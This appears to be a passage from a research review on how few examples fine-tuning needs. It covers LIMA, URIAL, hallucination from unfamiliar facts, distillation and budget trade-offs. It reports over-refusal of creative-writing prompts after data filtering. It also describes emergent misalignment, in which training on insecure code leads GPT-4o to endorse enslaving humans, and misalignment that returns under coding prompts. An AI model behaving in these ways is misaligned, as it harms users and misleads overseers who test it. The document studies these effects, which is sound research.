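| 6 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% |

A factor of ten per example is a modest requirement. A 100-token response meets it if each token is 2.3 per cent more probable under helpful answering than under the alternatives, because $1.023^{100} \approx 10$. At that rate, reaching even odds takes six examples if the odds start at a million to one against, and nine if they start at a billion to one. If each example only doubles the odds, starting from a million to one takes twenty. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of how rare the behaviour was, which is why a thousand documents can noticeably change a model trained on trillions of tokens.

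The calculation assumes that each example provides new evidence. The five-hundredth answer from one website mostly repeats the evidence from earlier answers, which is consistent with LIMA's failure to improve with more Stack Exchange data. Examples also can't distinguish between two behaviours that make them equally probable, such as always being helpful and being helpful only on the subjects the examples cover, so the model may generalise in unintended ways.

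Gradient training is also not exact Bayesian updating. In an exact Bayesian calculation, a repeated example would add nothing, yet Zhou and colleagues took their final version of LIMA from between the fifth and tenth passes through the data. The size of each training step also affects how much the model changes. So the Bayesian argument can explain why few examples might be enough, but it can't predict whether a developer needs 6, 60 or 1,000.

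This mechanism can't produce a skill to which the base model gives almost no probability. For example, selecting among existing behaviours can't supply facts about events after pretraining ended. A few worked solutions may tip a model towards careful, step-by-step writing, but they won't make its solutions correct unless the model could already use a method that produces correct ones. A developer would have to teach a missing method, and the argument gives no reason to think that a few examples would be enough for that.

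### What a base model already ranks highly

If selection is the right explanation, a base model should be able to tell a good answer from an irrelevant one before any fine-tuning. To test this, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, measured how often a model gave the right response to an instruction a higher probability than a response to some other instruction. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The base version of Llama-2-7B did so 80.4 per cent of the time, and a version fine-tuned on LIMA's data 77.4 per cent. For OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the figures were 74.5 and 74.3 per cent.

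Fine-tuning therefore didn't make the models better at matching responses to instructions. The base models failed as assistants because they gave even more probability to text that wasn't a response. For example, a base model might follow "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" with a request for a cake recipe.

It should then be possible to train a model on responses alone. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and OLMo on LIMA's 1,030 responses with every instruction left blank. In comparisons judged by another language model and corrected for length, the resulting Llama-2-7B beat the version trained with instructions 43.3 per cent of the time, where 50 would mean equal quality. The base model won 2.4 per cent of the time. For OLMo the figures were 43.7 and 4.7 per cent. Just under a tenth of LIMA's responses begin by rephrasing the instruction, which could have revealed the missing instructions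 to the model, but removing the rephrasing left the OLMo result almost unchanged.

They then trained models on a single narrow task and tested them on general instructions. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won against the version trained on LIMA.

| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9 | 10.4 |
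| School mathematics | 1,000 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1 | 6.3 |

A model trained only on poems could give an ordinary prose answer about how American states got their names. The mathematics model also answered most questions normally, though it often added four hash marks and a number at the end, as in its training data. But the chess model answered nearly everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is because chess games begin in so few ways. In terms of the selection argument, the poems and recipes may have raised the probability of a request being followed by a fitting response, while the chess records mostly raised the probability of chess.

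In their most extreme experiment, they did no training. They multiplied Llama-2-7B's token probabilities by those of a small program with three handwritten rules. The rules made the answer steadily more likely to end, penalised tokens already used in the answer, and raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 specific tokens by fixed amounts. With all three rules, the model won 24.4 per cent of comparisons with the LIMA version. Removing any one rule lowered this to between 10.4 and 16.3 per cent.

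These win rates are high only compared with a base model's. The rule-based model still lost about three quarters of its comparisons against a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a thousand examples, which is not a strong assistant. Llama 2's pretraining data may have included instructions and answers. OLMo's similar results are better evidence that ordinary text is enough, because its developers didn't intentionally include any instructions and answers.

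### Token-by-token comparisons

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for where fine-tuning changes a model's output. They had Llama-2-7B-chat, the assistant version of Meta's Llama-2-7B, answer 1,000 prompts. For each token in its answers, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the token the assistant had produced.

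The base model's first choice matched the assistant's token 77.7 per cent of the time, and its top three choices included that token 92.2 per cent of the time. Lin and colleagues report that 5 to 7 per cent of tokens fell outside the top three across three pairs of models, slightly less than the 7.8 per cent those averages imply. Many of these tokens set the tone or structure of an answer, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "Remember", or belonged to refusals and warnings. The differences were largest at the beginning of an answer. In the answer to a question about dogs, the base model's first choices already included the key word, "Chihuahua", and the facts about its size.

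This fits the idea that the assistant uses knowledge from pretraining, but the percentages make the two models look more alike than they are. In a 300-token answer, about 67 tokens would differ from the base model's top-ranked token, and around 20 would fall outside its top three. Many tokens are also easy to predict from the text before them, so even different models would often rank the same token first. The base model also always received the assistant's text up to that point, so the test showed that it could continue a good answer, but not that it would have started one.

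Hewitt and colleagues also doubt that rare changes have to be simple. They point out that a weak chess program might choose the same move as a strong one 95 per cent of the time, but working out which of the other moves to change could still be very hard.

### Making an assistant with a prompt

If the difference lies mostly in how an answer begins and what style it follows, a suitable prompt might be enough to produce it. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a method that leaves the base model's parameters unchanged. They put a prompt of 1,011 tokens (671 words) before the user's question. It describes a helpful and responsible assistant, then gives three example questions with carefully written answers. In one example, the user asks how to torture a friend who stole some money, and the assistant declines, sympathises and suggests something better.

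GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary prompts for helpfulness, clarity, accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the answers to 200 harmful prompts for safety. The table gives the averages, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Base model | Simple template | URIAL | Developer's fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
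| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Three examples and a page of instructions beat fine-tuning on this test for the two stronger base models, but not for Llama-2-7B. The style of the examples accounted for much of the improvement, since the same base model scored only 3.18 with plain examples that hadn't been rewritten. Llama-2-7B's safety score rose from 1.57 with the template to 4.29 with URIAL. With eight examples it reached 4.97, but all the model's other scores fell.

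Three examples is a very small amount of human writing, but the prompt also draws on a great deal of earlier human data, much as synthetic examples do. The researchers already knew what a popular answer looked like. They modelled the numbered lists and friendly summaries on ChatGPT and similar assistants, whose habits they attribute to training on large amounts of human feedback. They adapted the general instructions from those for Llama-2-chat.

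A prompt can make a model's answers look like a good assistant's without making them nearly as reliable. Lin and colleagues found that the open models were weak at programming and mathematics, with or without URIAL, and say that fine-tuning may still be necessary for such tasks. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-2 models on the GSM8K maths word problems. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 3.7 per cent by itself and 4.9 per cent with URIAL, while Meta's chat version solved 23.0 per cent. The 13-billion-parameter model solved 6.6 per cent by itself and 17.7 per cent with URIAL, and its chat version solved 32.4 per cent. URIAL also improved accuracy on TruthfulQA much less than Meta's training did.

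### Where in the network the change lies

Chen and colleagues mainly wanted to separate changes of style from deeper changes. They froze everything before the last layer in base Llama 2 models and trained that layer to reproduce the token probabilities of the corresponding chat models. The last layer of a language model turns the result of the earlier computation into a score for each possible next token. Training it could therefore change how the model turned its internal results into words without changing how it computed those results.

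Changing the last layer was enough to remove all the unsafe and toxic responses in the tests, as Meta's full training had. On average, it recovered 78 per cent of the chat models' improvement on TruthfulQA but only 58 per cent on GSM8K. In one problem, a customer buys pastries for \$204, \$160 and \$330. The altered base model set out the steps neatly, as an assistant would, but gave the total as \$894 instead of \$694. Only one digit was wrong, so the answer would have scored highly on a count of matching tokens.

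The safety result suggests that refusal is partly a matter of style, but not that it takes little data to learn. Chen and colleagues copied refusal behavior from chat models for which Meta had collected more than a million human comparisons. When they instead fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter base model on LIMA's thousand examples, its harmfulness score rose from 3.84 to 4.63, compared with 1.00 for the fully trained chat model. Examples that make a model more willing to answer can evidently also make it more willing to answer harmful requests.

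*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their fine-tuned versions at every layer, for models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The two versions' internal representations stayed very similar through most of the network and diverged in the final layers. In a 32-billion-parameter model, a standard measure of similarity stayed above 0.98 for the first 56 layers and then fell to about 0.94. The final layers also had the largest parameter changes.

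The final layers change most in ordinary fine-tuning, but they are not necessarily the best ones to train. Zhao and colleagues divided each model into five blocks and added trainable parameters to different blocks, keeping the number of added parameters roughly constant. On GSM8K, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 13.5 per cent when they trained only the final block and 19 per cent when they trained all five. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5 per cent when they trained a single block at neither end of the network and 28 per cent when they trained all five.

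Some of the evidence is weaker than the overall pattern suggests. When Zhao and colleagues swapped blocks between base and fine-tuned models, scores on one general-knowledge test changed by only 0.001 to 0.003, too little to show which layers matter. Their 32-billion-parameter model's best GSM8K score was 32 per cent, lower than the 7-billion-parameter model's, so something other than the model's ability probably limited the results. Still, the findings fit Chen and colleagues' result that the last layer can supply much of an assistant's style but only part of its arithmetic ability.

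### The length of the shortest program

Small training sets, prompts and changes to a few parameters all suggest that adapting a model takes little information, but a thousand examples and a 671-word prompt are hard to compare. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a common measure. A task $\mathcal{T}$ consists of a set of inputs, how often each occurs, and a rule for scoring the outputs. Its complexity at performance $d$, given a model with weights $\theta$, is the length of the shortest program that reaches an average score of at least $d$ when it can use the model:

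$$C(\mathcal{T}_d \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_{\mathcal{T}}(P_\theta) \ge d\}.$$

Here $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ with access to the weights, which don't count towards its length. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that a short program with access to a pretrained model is enough for many useful tasks that would otherwise need a very long one. Because the definition includes the required performance, the hypothesis can be true of a task at 70 per cent accuracy but false at 95.

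Nobody can compute the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short ones in three ways.

The first way is to put training examples in the program, which fine-tunes the model on them when it runs. The researchers used the model to compress the examples, so text to which it assigns probability $p$ takes about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. This is the selection argument in another form, since picking out a behaviour with a probability of one in a million takes about 20 bits. The second way is to train a small set of additional parameters in advance and store those instead of the data. The third is to store a compressed prompt, with a few examples and sometimes a task description, and leave the model's weights unchanged.

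Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among medium-length ones, and stored parameters among the longest. The table shows some of the results for base models on GSM8K, English–French translation (scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations) and IFEval, a set of instructions with rules that software can check, such as avoiding commas.

| Base model and task | Program length | Result |
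|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B, GSM8K | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B, GSM8K | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B, translation | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.43 BLEU, up from 22.63 |
| All three models, IFEval | just over 10 million bits (about 1.25 megabytes) | best score reached |
| SmolLM3, GSM8K | 50 billion bits (about 6.2 gigabytes) | plateau, at 58.4% |

Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of the GSM8K problems. A program of 545 bytes (4,360 bits), about as much as a short paragraph of plain text, can raise one of them to 72.2 per cent. Much of that program may not describe mathematics. If it used a prompt, the Python script for the prompt methods took up 3,704 bits, and the compressed prompt took up only about 650.

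Going from 72.2 to 78.4 per cent required a program about 275 times as long. This helps reconcile the hypothesis with the continued gains in reasoning that Raghavendra and colleagues found. A tiny amount of information can make most of an ability available, while the last few points may need far more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept that very high performance on some tasks could require an arbitrarily large amount of information.

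They also disagree with Chen and colleagues about what "superficial" should mean. They see no reason to count only the knowledge that the output layer can reach. On Olmo3-7B, training only that layer gave programs that were neither short nor accurate.

### From program length to training data

All these lengths are upper bounds, since a longer search might find a shorter program. The 6.2 gigabytes for SmolLM3 is probably a very loose bound. It is about the size of the model's 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each, so the program seems to have stored a whole new set of weights. The researchers produced such weights by fine-tuning on a dataset that compresses to about 30 million bits, or less than 4 megabytes. A program that stored this dataset and repeated the training should, in principle, produce the same weights and be less than a thousandth as long.

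The researchers also had no practical way to estimate how long a program would have to be without a pretrained model. They could therefore show that short programs exist once the model is available, but not how much of the necessary information came from the model. When they tried the same methods on randomly initialised networks, the best result for an untrained Olmo3-7B was 1.1 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 67.6 per cent for the pretrained version.

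After post-training, much shorter programs could reach high scores. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score and 25 million to reach its best IFEval score, which is above the rough 10 million given for all the models. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved scores further. But the post-training data for both SmolLM3 and Olmo3 included training material for these two tasks. Some of the reduction in program length may therefore come from practice on similar questions rather than from general abilities becoming easier to reach.

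The measure counts only the finished parameters towards the program's length, not the search that found them. This is its most important limit for a developer deciding how much data to collect. The stored parameters came from training on the full sets, which had 395,000 examples for mathematics and 37,000 for instruction following. The researchers generated the instruction-following examples by having a larger Olmo model attempt each prompt ten times and keeping the correct answers. Anyone who wanted to find the same parameters would first have to collect those examples or similar ones.

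## What small demonstration sets fail to teach

A person who writes a demonstration usually knows whether the answer is true, but the model trained on it may not have learned that fact in pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss whether or not it has. For example, one public dataset pairs the question "Where is Benedict located?" with the answer "Hubbard County". Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, never gave that answer.

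Training on this example makes "Hubbard County" more probable. The model might memorise the fact, but it might also become more inclined to name a plausible place whenever it is asked about a town it has no information on. That habit would produce hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. More demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't correct the habit, even if every answer in them were true.

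### Training on unfamiliar facts

Gekhman and colleagues tested what the base model already knew by sampling 170 answers to each question, varying the worked examples in the prompt. They called a fact unknown if none of the answers was right. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on training sets of equal size, each about six times as large as LIMA's, with different shares of unknown facts.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. The table compares three of the training sets, each containing one kind of fact. "Best point" means training stopped when accuracy on held-back questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes. After 50 passes, the model had memorised its whole training set.

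| Facts in the training set | All test questions, best point (%) | All test questions, 50 passes (%) | Well-known facts, best point (%) | Well-known facts, 50 passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model always right | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Base model sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After long training on unknown facts, the model got 44 per cent of the questions about well-known facts wrong, although the base model had answered them reliably. Stopping early avoided most of the damage. But a developer who trains on many tasks at once may not find one stopping point that suits them all, and LIMA and InstructGPT both kept improving after the point where a developer going by held-out loss would have stopped.

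The best training set contained facts the base model got right only some of the time. Gekhman and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning teaches more than style, because the choice of facts affected how well the model used what it had learned in pretraining.

The damage also spread to other kinds of question. Training on locations the model didn't know could make it worse at naming the founders of organisations. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that it had probably learned to answer without any basis in its knowledge. They also took a training set in which the model knew half the answers and replaced the other half with "I don't know". The model trained on this set answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. That works out at 36 per cent of all questions right and 22 per cent wrong, compared with 43 and 57 per cent for the model trained on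 the real answers.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They reproduced the loss in Qwen and Llama models, then taught a small Qwen model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some of the places had names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers. After 10,000 invented facts, accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points with the realistic names and 2.1 points with the identifiers. After a million, the drops were 39 points with the realistic names and no more than 4 with the identifiers.

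All the invented facts were equally unknown to the model, so a general habit of guessing should have done similar damage in both cases. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mostly interfere with the model's representations of similar old ones. This is good evidence about why models forget facts, but the test covered only questions the model could answer at the start, so it doesn't settle whether models also learn to guess about things they never knew.

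Factual accuracy fell less with ordinary instruction data. After training on 15,000 Alpaca examples, it ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below the base model's. Adding a penalty for diverging from an earlier copy of the model's probabilities cut the drop from the peak to 1.7 points. A developer can therefore prevent much of this forgetting without collecting more human data.

### Fitting demonstrations to the model

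In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested more directly for the habit of guessing, using 3,468 examples with responses that volunteers wrote for the Open Assistant project. They had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini split each response into separate claims and write five questions about each factual claim. The base model, Qwen3-4B, answered every question twice. The researchers counted a claim as known if the model gave a supporting answer to at least two of the five questions and a contradicting answer to no more than two.

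About 21 per cent of the factual claims failed this test. GPT-5-mini then rewrote the responses without those claims, or replaced a response with a refusal if too little was left. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of the base model, one on the original responses, one on the rewritten responses and one on the full Tülu 3 set, and asked each for biographies of 500 people.

| Training data | Claims supported by Wikipedia (%) | Number of supported claims | Refusals |
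|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 36.0 | 5,061 | 4 |
| Rewritten responses | 56.2 | 2,561 | 252 |
| Tülu 3 | 34.4 | 2,689 | 1 |

By my arithmetic, rewriting the data cut unsupported claims from about 9,000 to about 2,000, but it also halved the number of supported ones. Almost all the additional refusals were about people for whom the model trained on the original responses had made things up. The model trained on the rewritten data also became too cautious elsewhere, refusing 30 of 541 prompts in a test of instruction following. Most of the refused prompts were requests for creative writing.

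The Tülu 3 set has about 270 times as many examples, but the model trained on it was no more accurate about people, which suggests that more data alone doesn't solve the problem.

In a more controlled experiment, Becker and colleagues used the same prompts each time, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and varied only which factual claims the answers kept. When the answers kept only claims the model already knew, 51.8 per cent of the claims in its biographies were supported and it refused 214 times. With half known and half unknown claims, 39.5 per cent were supported and it refused 13 times. With only unknown claims, 39.1 per cent were supported and it refused 4 times. The 302 refusals apparently had little effect unless the other examples stayed within what the model knew. The answers with only known claims were somewhat longer, which could account for part of the difference, and the experiment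 covered one model and one dataset.

If these results hold more widely, human demonstrations are less reusable than they look, because a set that suits one base model may train another to guess. The volunteers couldn't have known which facts a future Qwen model would learn. A developer could check the set against each new model, as Becker and colleagues did, but their method needs a strong second model and many queries for every claim.

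Later stages of training can also help. Unlike demonstrations, the comparisons and scores they use can penalise a confident mistake. In biographies written by Olmo 3 7B, the share of supported claims rose from 30.7 per cent after supervised fine-tuning to 45.7 per cent after preference training and 51.8 per cent after reinforcement learning. Refusals rose over the same stages, from 9 to 200 and then 229.

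### Copying a stronger model's style

Distillation data is especially likely to contain unfamiliar facts, because the stronger model usually knows things the weaker one doesn't. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of conversations, mostly with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

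The models' style had become very similar to ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also did so 13 per cent of the time and the model trained on 150 million tokens 81 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for a second sample from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 99 per cent within the first 20 million tokens. But accuracy fell on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

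| Training data | LLaMA 7B (%) | LLaMA 13B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31 per cent. Six thousand examples close to the test helped much more than a far larger set of general conversations. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that matching ChatGPT broadly would take either an enormous, varied imitation set or a better base model, and they recommended improving the base model. Imitation did have one clear benefit, which was that the models' output became less toxic because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT does.

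Later distillation results weaken this conclusion for reasoning. Both s1 and the model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 did well at competition mathematics after imitating worked solutions, so imitation can transfer more than style. Base models were much better by then, an improvement Gudibande and colleagues had recommended, and a model that has already learned the necessary mathematics can apply an imitated method to a new problem.

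Facts are different because a model can't use a good method to work out where a stranger was born. In Becker and colleagues' tests, training on the Tülu 3 data, most of which stronger models wrote, produced biographies no more accurate than training on 3,468 answers from volunteers did. So the 2023 warning seems to have held up better for factual knowledge than for mathematics.

### Six thousand examples of insecure code

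Small training sets can also change far more than a developer intends. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes a case first reported in a February 2025 preprint. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning to the user.

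The model learned the task and wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also began giving harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. It might say that AIs should enslave humans when asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, or suggest taking expired medicine when a bored user asked for something to do. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time after the training and never before it. The newer GPT-4.1 did so about 50 per cent of the time, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini showed little or no effect.

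These rates depend on the questions and the scoring, so they don't show how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use. According to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and answers scoring below 30 counted as misaligned. The researchers left out incoherent answers.

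Three controls help explain the result. Training on secure code for the same 6,000 prompts didn't produce similar behaviour. Neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests, so the effect isn't just a loss of refusals. The most informative control used the same insecure code but changed the prompts so that the user asked for it, for example to teach a class, and this didn't produce the broad misalignment either. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent implied by the examples matters more than the code itself.

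This fits the selection argument well. A malicious assistant is much more likely than a helpful one to add a security flaw to someone's program without saying so, so each such example raises the odds of malicious behaviour in general. If the user has asked for a flaw, a helpful assistant would write the same code, and the example is very weak evidence of which kind of assistant is writing.

Emergent misalignment therefore shows the same data efficiency as PALMS or LIMA, but the result is unwanted. In both PALMS and the emergent misalignment experiment, a small training set changed the model's behaviour on questions it hadn't trained on. A developer who relies on this kind of generalisation can't easily limit it to the changes they want.

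Later experiments have found the effect in many other settings:

- *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes sets of 6,000 questions in several fields, with correct or incorrect advice. All the incorrect sets misaligned GPT-4o more than insecure code did, and subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones.
- Betley and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on 14,927 number sequences from a model that they had told to be evil. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect was strongest when the test questions had the same format as the training data.
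- *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment scores after training on insecure code in two GPT and two Qwen models, with secure code as a control.
- Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, stress that the misalignment is broad but uneven, with large differences between test questions.

The finding about subtle errors is the most worrying for anyone who commissions human demonstrations, because reviewers are more likely to miss such errors. But a few bad examples are probably not enough to cause broad misalignment. In experiments that Betley and colleagues cite, at least 75 per cent of a mixed set had to be insecure code before it appeared. Nearly all the harmful training sets were at least partly synthetic. In the one experiment they mention that used incorrect answers from people, the model became broadly misaligned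 but was often incoherent.

### How easily the changes reverse

Small amounts of later training can weaken refusals that a model has already learned. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, developed a theory of why such changes tend to revert. Let $a$ be the probability that the model's answer to a prompt is aligned, for example that it is safe. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the next token is token $i$ if the answer turns out to be aligned, and $r_i$ the corresponding probability if it doesn't. Later training then changes $a$ in two ways. The "driving force" depends on whether the new examples look more like the aligned answers or the others. The "rebound force" depends only on the model's own probabilities. In the simplest version of the theory, it is

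$$F_{\text{rebound}} = -a\sum_i q_i^2 + (1-a)\sum_i r_i^2.$$

A negative value pushes the model away from aligned answers. The sums measure how concentrated the model's probability is. Suppose $a = 0.9$ and unaligned answers have 20 equally likely first tokens, so $\sum r_i^2 = 0.05$. If aligned answers also have 20 equally likely first tokens, the rebound force is $-0.04$. With only two, the force is $-0.445$, about 11 times as strong.

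Supervised fine-tuning lowers the probability of responses that the model would have written but the new examples don't contain. The drop can be largest for a response to which the model had assigned most of its probability. A small set of refusals is likely to repeat a few stock phrases, so the theory predicts that its effects will be easier to undo than those of a more varied set. Huang and colleagues report that experiments with more and less diverse safety data were consistent with this. If they are right, a developer who wants durable refusals should prioritize varied examples over a larger number of them. The theory is only an approximation, though, because it describes small training steps and assumes that the way examples influence one another stays fairly stable.

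The same formula applies to unwanted behaviour, so a strongly misaligned model should also tend to revert. In experiments on safety, emergent misalignment and the sentiment of text, models that had lost a behaviour relearned it faster than they had first learned it. Repeating some of the original alignment data after other training may therefore restore good behaviour with less training than it first took.

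A developer may find it harder to tell when the repair is complete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes an attempt to repair GPT-4o after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code had made it misaligned. The repair used a larger set, 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Misaligned answers to the standard questions fell to about 0.1 per cent, so a developer who ran only that test could have concluded that the repair had worked completely. But when the prompt also contained instructions for a coding assistant, substantial misalignment returned on two of the eight questions.

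### From chat answers to agents

Nearly all of these tests examine a model's answer to a single question. Developers also use models as agents, which carry out a task over many steps by running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Good results on chat may not carry over to agent tasks, for several reasons.

An agent spends much of its time reading and writing code, file contents and error messages, which don't look much like the conversations in a typical demonstration set. Betley and colleagues found that every model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers more often when asked to format its answers as Python code, including some models that had seemed normal in ordinary conversation. A model can therefore behave well in chat but worse in the format an agent uses.

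Agents also have more opportunities to go wrong. If a model had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of misbehaving at each step, it would have about an even chance of misbehaving at least once in 700 steps. One bad step can also lead to others, as in the theory of compounding errors. Agents' mistakes can also do more harm, since deleting a file is worse than recommending that someone delete it.

Some evidence suggests that changes in a model's chat behavior extend to its decisions. Models trained on insecure code did markedly worse than the controls on Machiavelli, a benchmark that measures how often a model violates ethical norms in social situations. The benchmark is still a simulation, and Betley and colleagues warn that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

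None of these experiments varies the number of demonstrations of good conduct and then measures how an agent behaves, so they don't show how many an agent would need. The scores in *SWE-Master* rise with the number of demonstrations, but they measure only whether a software repair worked. An agent could pass that test while ignoring an instruction to leave other files alone. To measure the effect on conduct, a developer would need demonstrations in which the agent stops, asks for permission or reports its own mistake, and a test in which doing so makes it less likely to finish the task.

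### Whose judgement the examples carry

Even a set that taught all of this reliably would teach it as the people who wrote the examples saw it. A small set usually reflects the choices of a few people, as the LIMA and PALMS sets did.

For InstructGPT, which had about 40 contractors, Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predicted the judgements of labelers whose data they had not trained on. The models were right 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for the labelers they had trained on. (Any two contractors agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time.)

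The small gap between familiar and unfamiliar labelers shows that the reward models had learned more than the quirks of particular individuals. But the held-out labelers came from the same suppliers and had passed the same screening, so the result is little evidence of how well the models would predict the preferences of people OpenAI would not have hired.

Collecting more judgements from the same people doesn't fix this. Suppose that the public is evenly divided on whether an assistant should add a moral warning to a certain kind of answer, and that each person has a settled view. If a developer picks $m$ people at random, the standard error of the estimated share who want the warning is

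$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{m}}.$$

If a population is evenly split over whether an answer is good, the share of a random sample of 40 people who approve of it has a standard error of 7.9 percentage points. With 400 people, the standard error falls to 2.5 points. For either sample size, it stays the same whether each person judges one such answer or a thousand. More judgements per person reduce careless errors and cover more kinds of prompt, but they don't add the opinions of more people.

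Developers don't pick people at random either. If 70 per cent of the contractors available from one supplier want the warning, hiring more of them will only make the estimate of 70 per cent more precise. Correcting the sampling bias would require recruiting different people, or at least giving more weight to those the supplier underrepresents.

Reinforcement learning can turn a majority preference among labelers into nearly uniform behaviour. If 60 per cent of labelers prefer the answer with a warning, the Bradley–Terry model represents this split accurately, as a score difference of about 0.41. But reinforcement learning favours the answer with the higher score, so the assistant may end up adding the warning nearly every time, even though 40 per cent of labelers preferred the answer without it. The penalty for straying from the starting model reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

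Small sets do have the advantage that people outside the company could read every example. PALMS also had a written position for each subject, so someone who disagrees with the model's advice on health can find the position behind it and propose a different one. It would be very hard to work out which of Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons had led to a particular answer.

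## Human demonstrations, human comparisons and synthetic data at equal cost

A thousand training examples can cost $50,000 if people write them carefully, or about $10 if models write and judge them. Most experiments comparing human and synthetic data use equal numbers of each. This is a good way to find out which kind of example is better, but a developer deciding which to buy also has to consider price, because one human example can cost as much as a hundred or more synthetic ones.

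An equal-budget experiment fixes the amount of money instead. If a demonstration costs $c_d$, a human comparison $c_h$ and a synthetic comparison $c_s$, a developer with budget $B$ can buy any quantities $n_d$, $n_h$ and $n_s$ for which

$$c_d n_d + c_h n_h + c_s n_s = B.$$

The researcher then compares models trained on several such combinations. The results depend on prices as well as the data, so a change in wages or in the cost of running a model can reverse them.

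### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and comparisons

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) fine-tuned models more than 1,000 times, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They studied four tasks separately: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following instructions with checkable constraints, and solving GSM8K's school mathematics problems. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, and demonstrations made up 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of each budget.

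To train on comparisons, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but replaces the reward model's score with

$$s(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and $\beta$ controls how closely training holds the model to that copy. A response's score is therefore the change in the logarithm of its probability since the start of this stage, multiplied by $\beta$.

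With fewer than about 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, the best mixtures had more comparisons than demonstrations, for example three to one. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with a quarter demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters demonstrations. On mathematics, though, the best mixture was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

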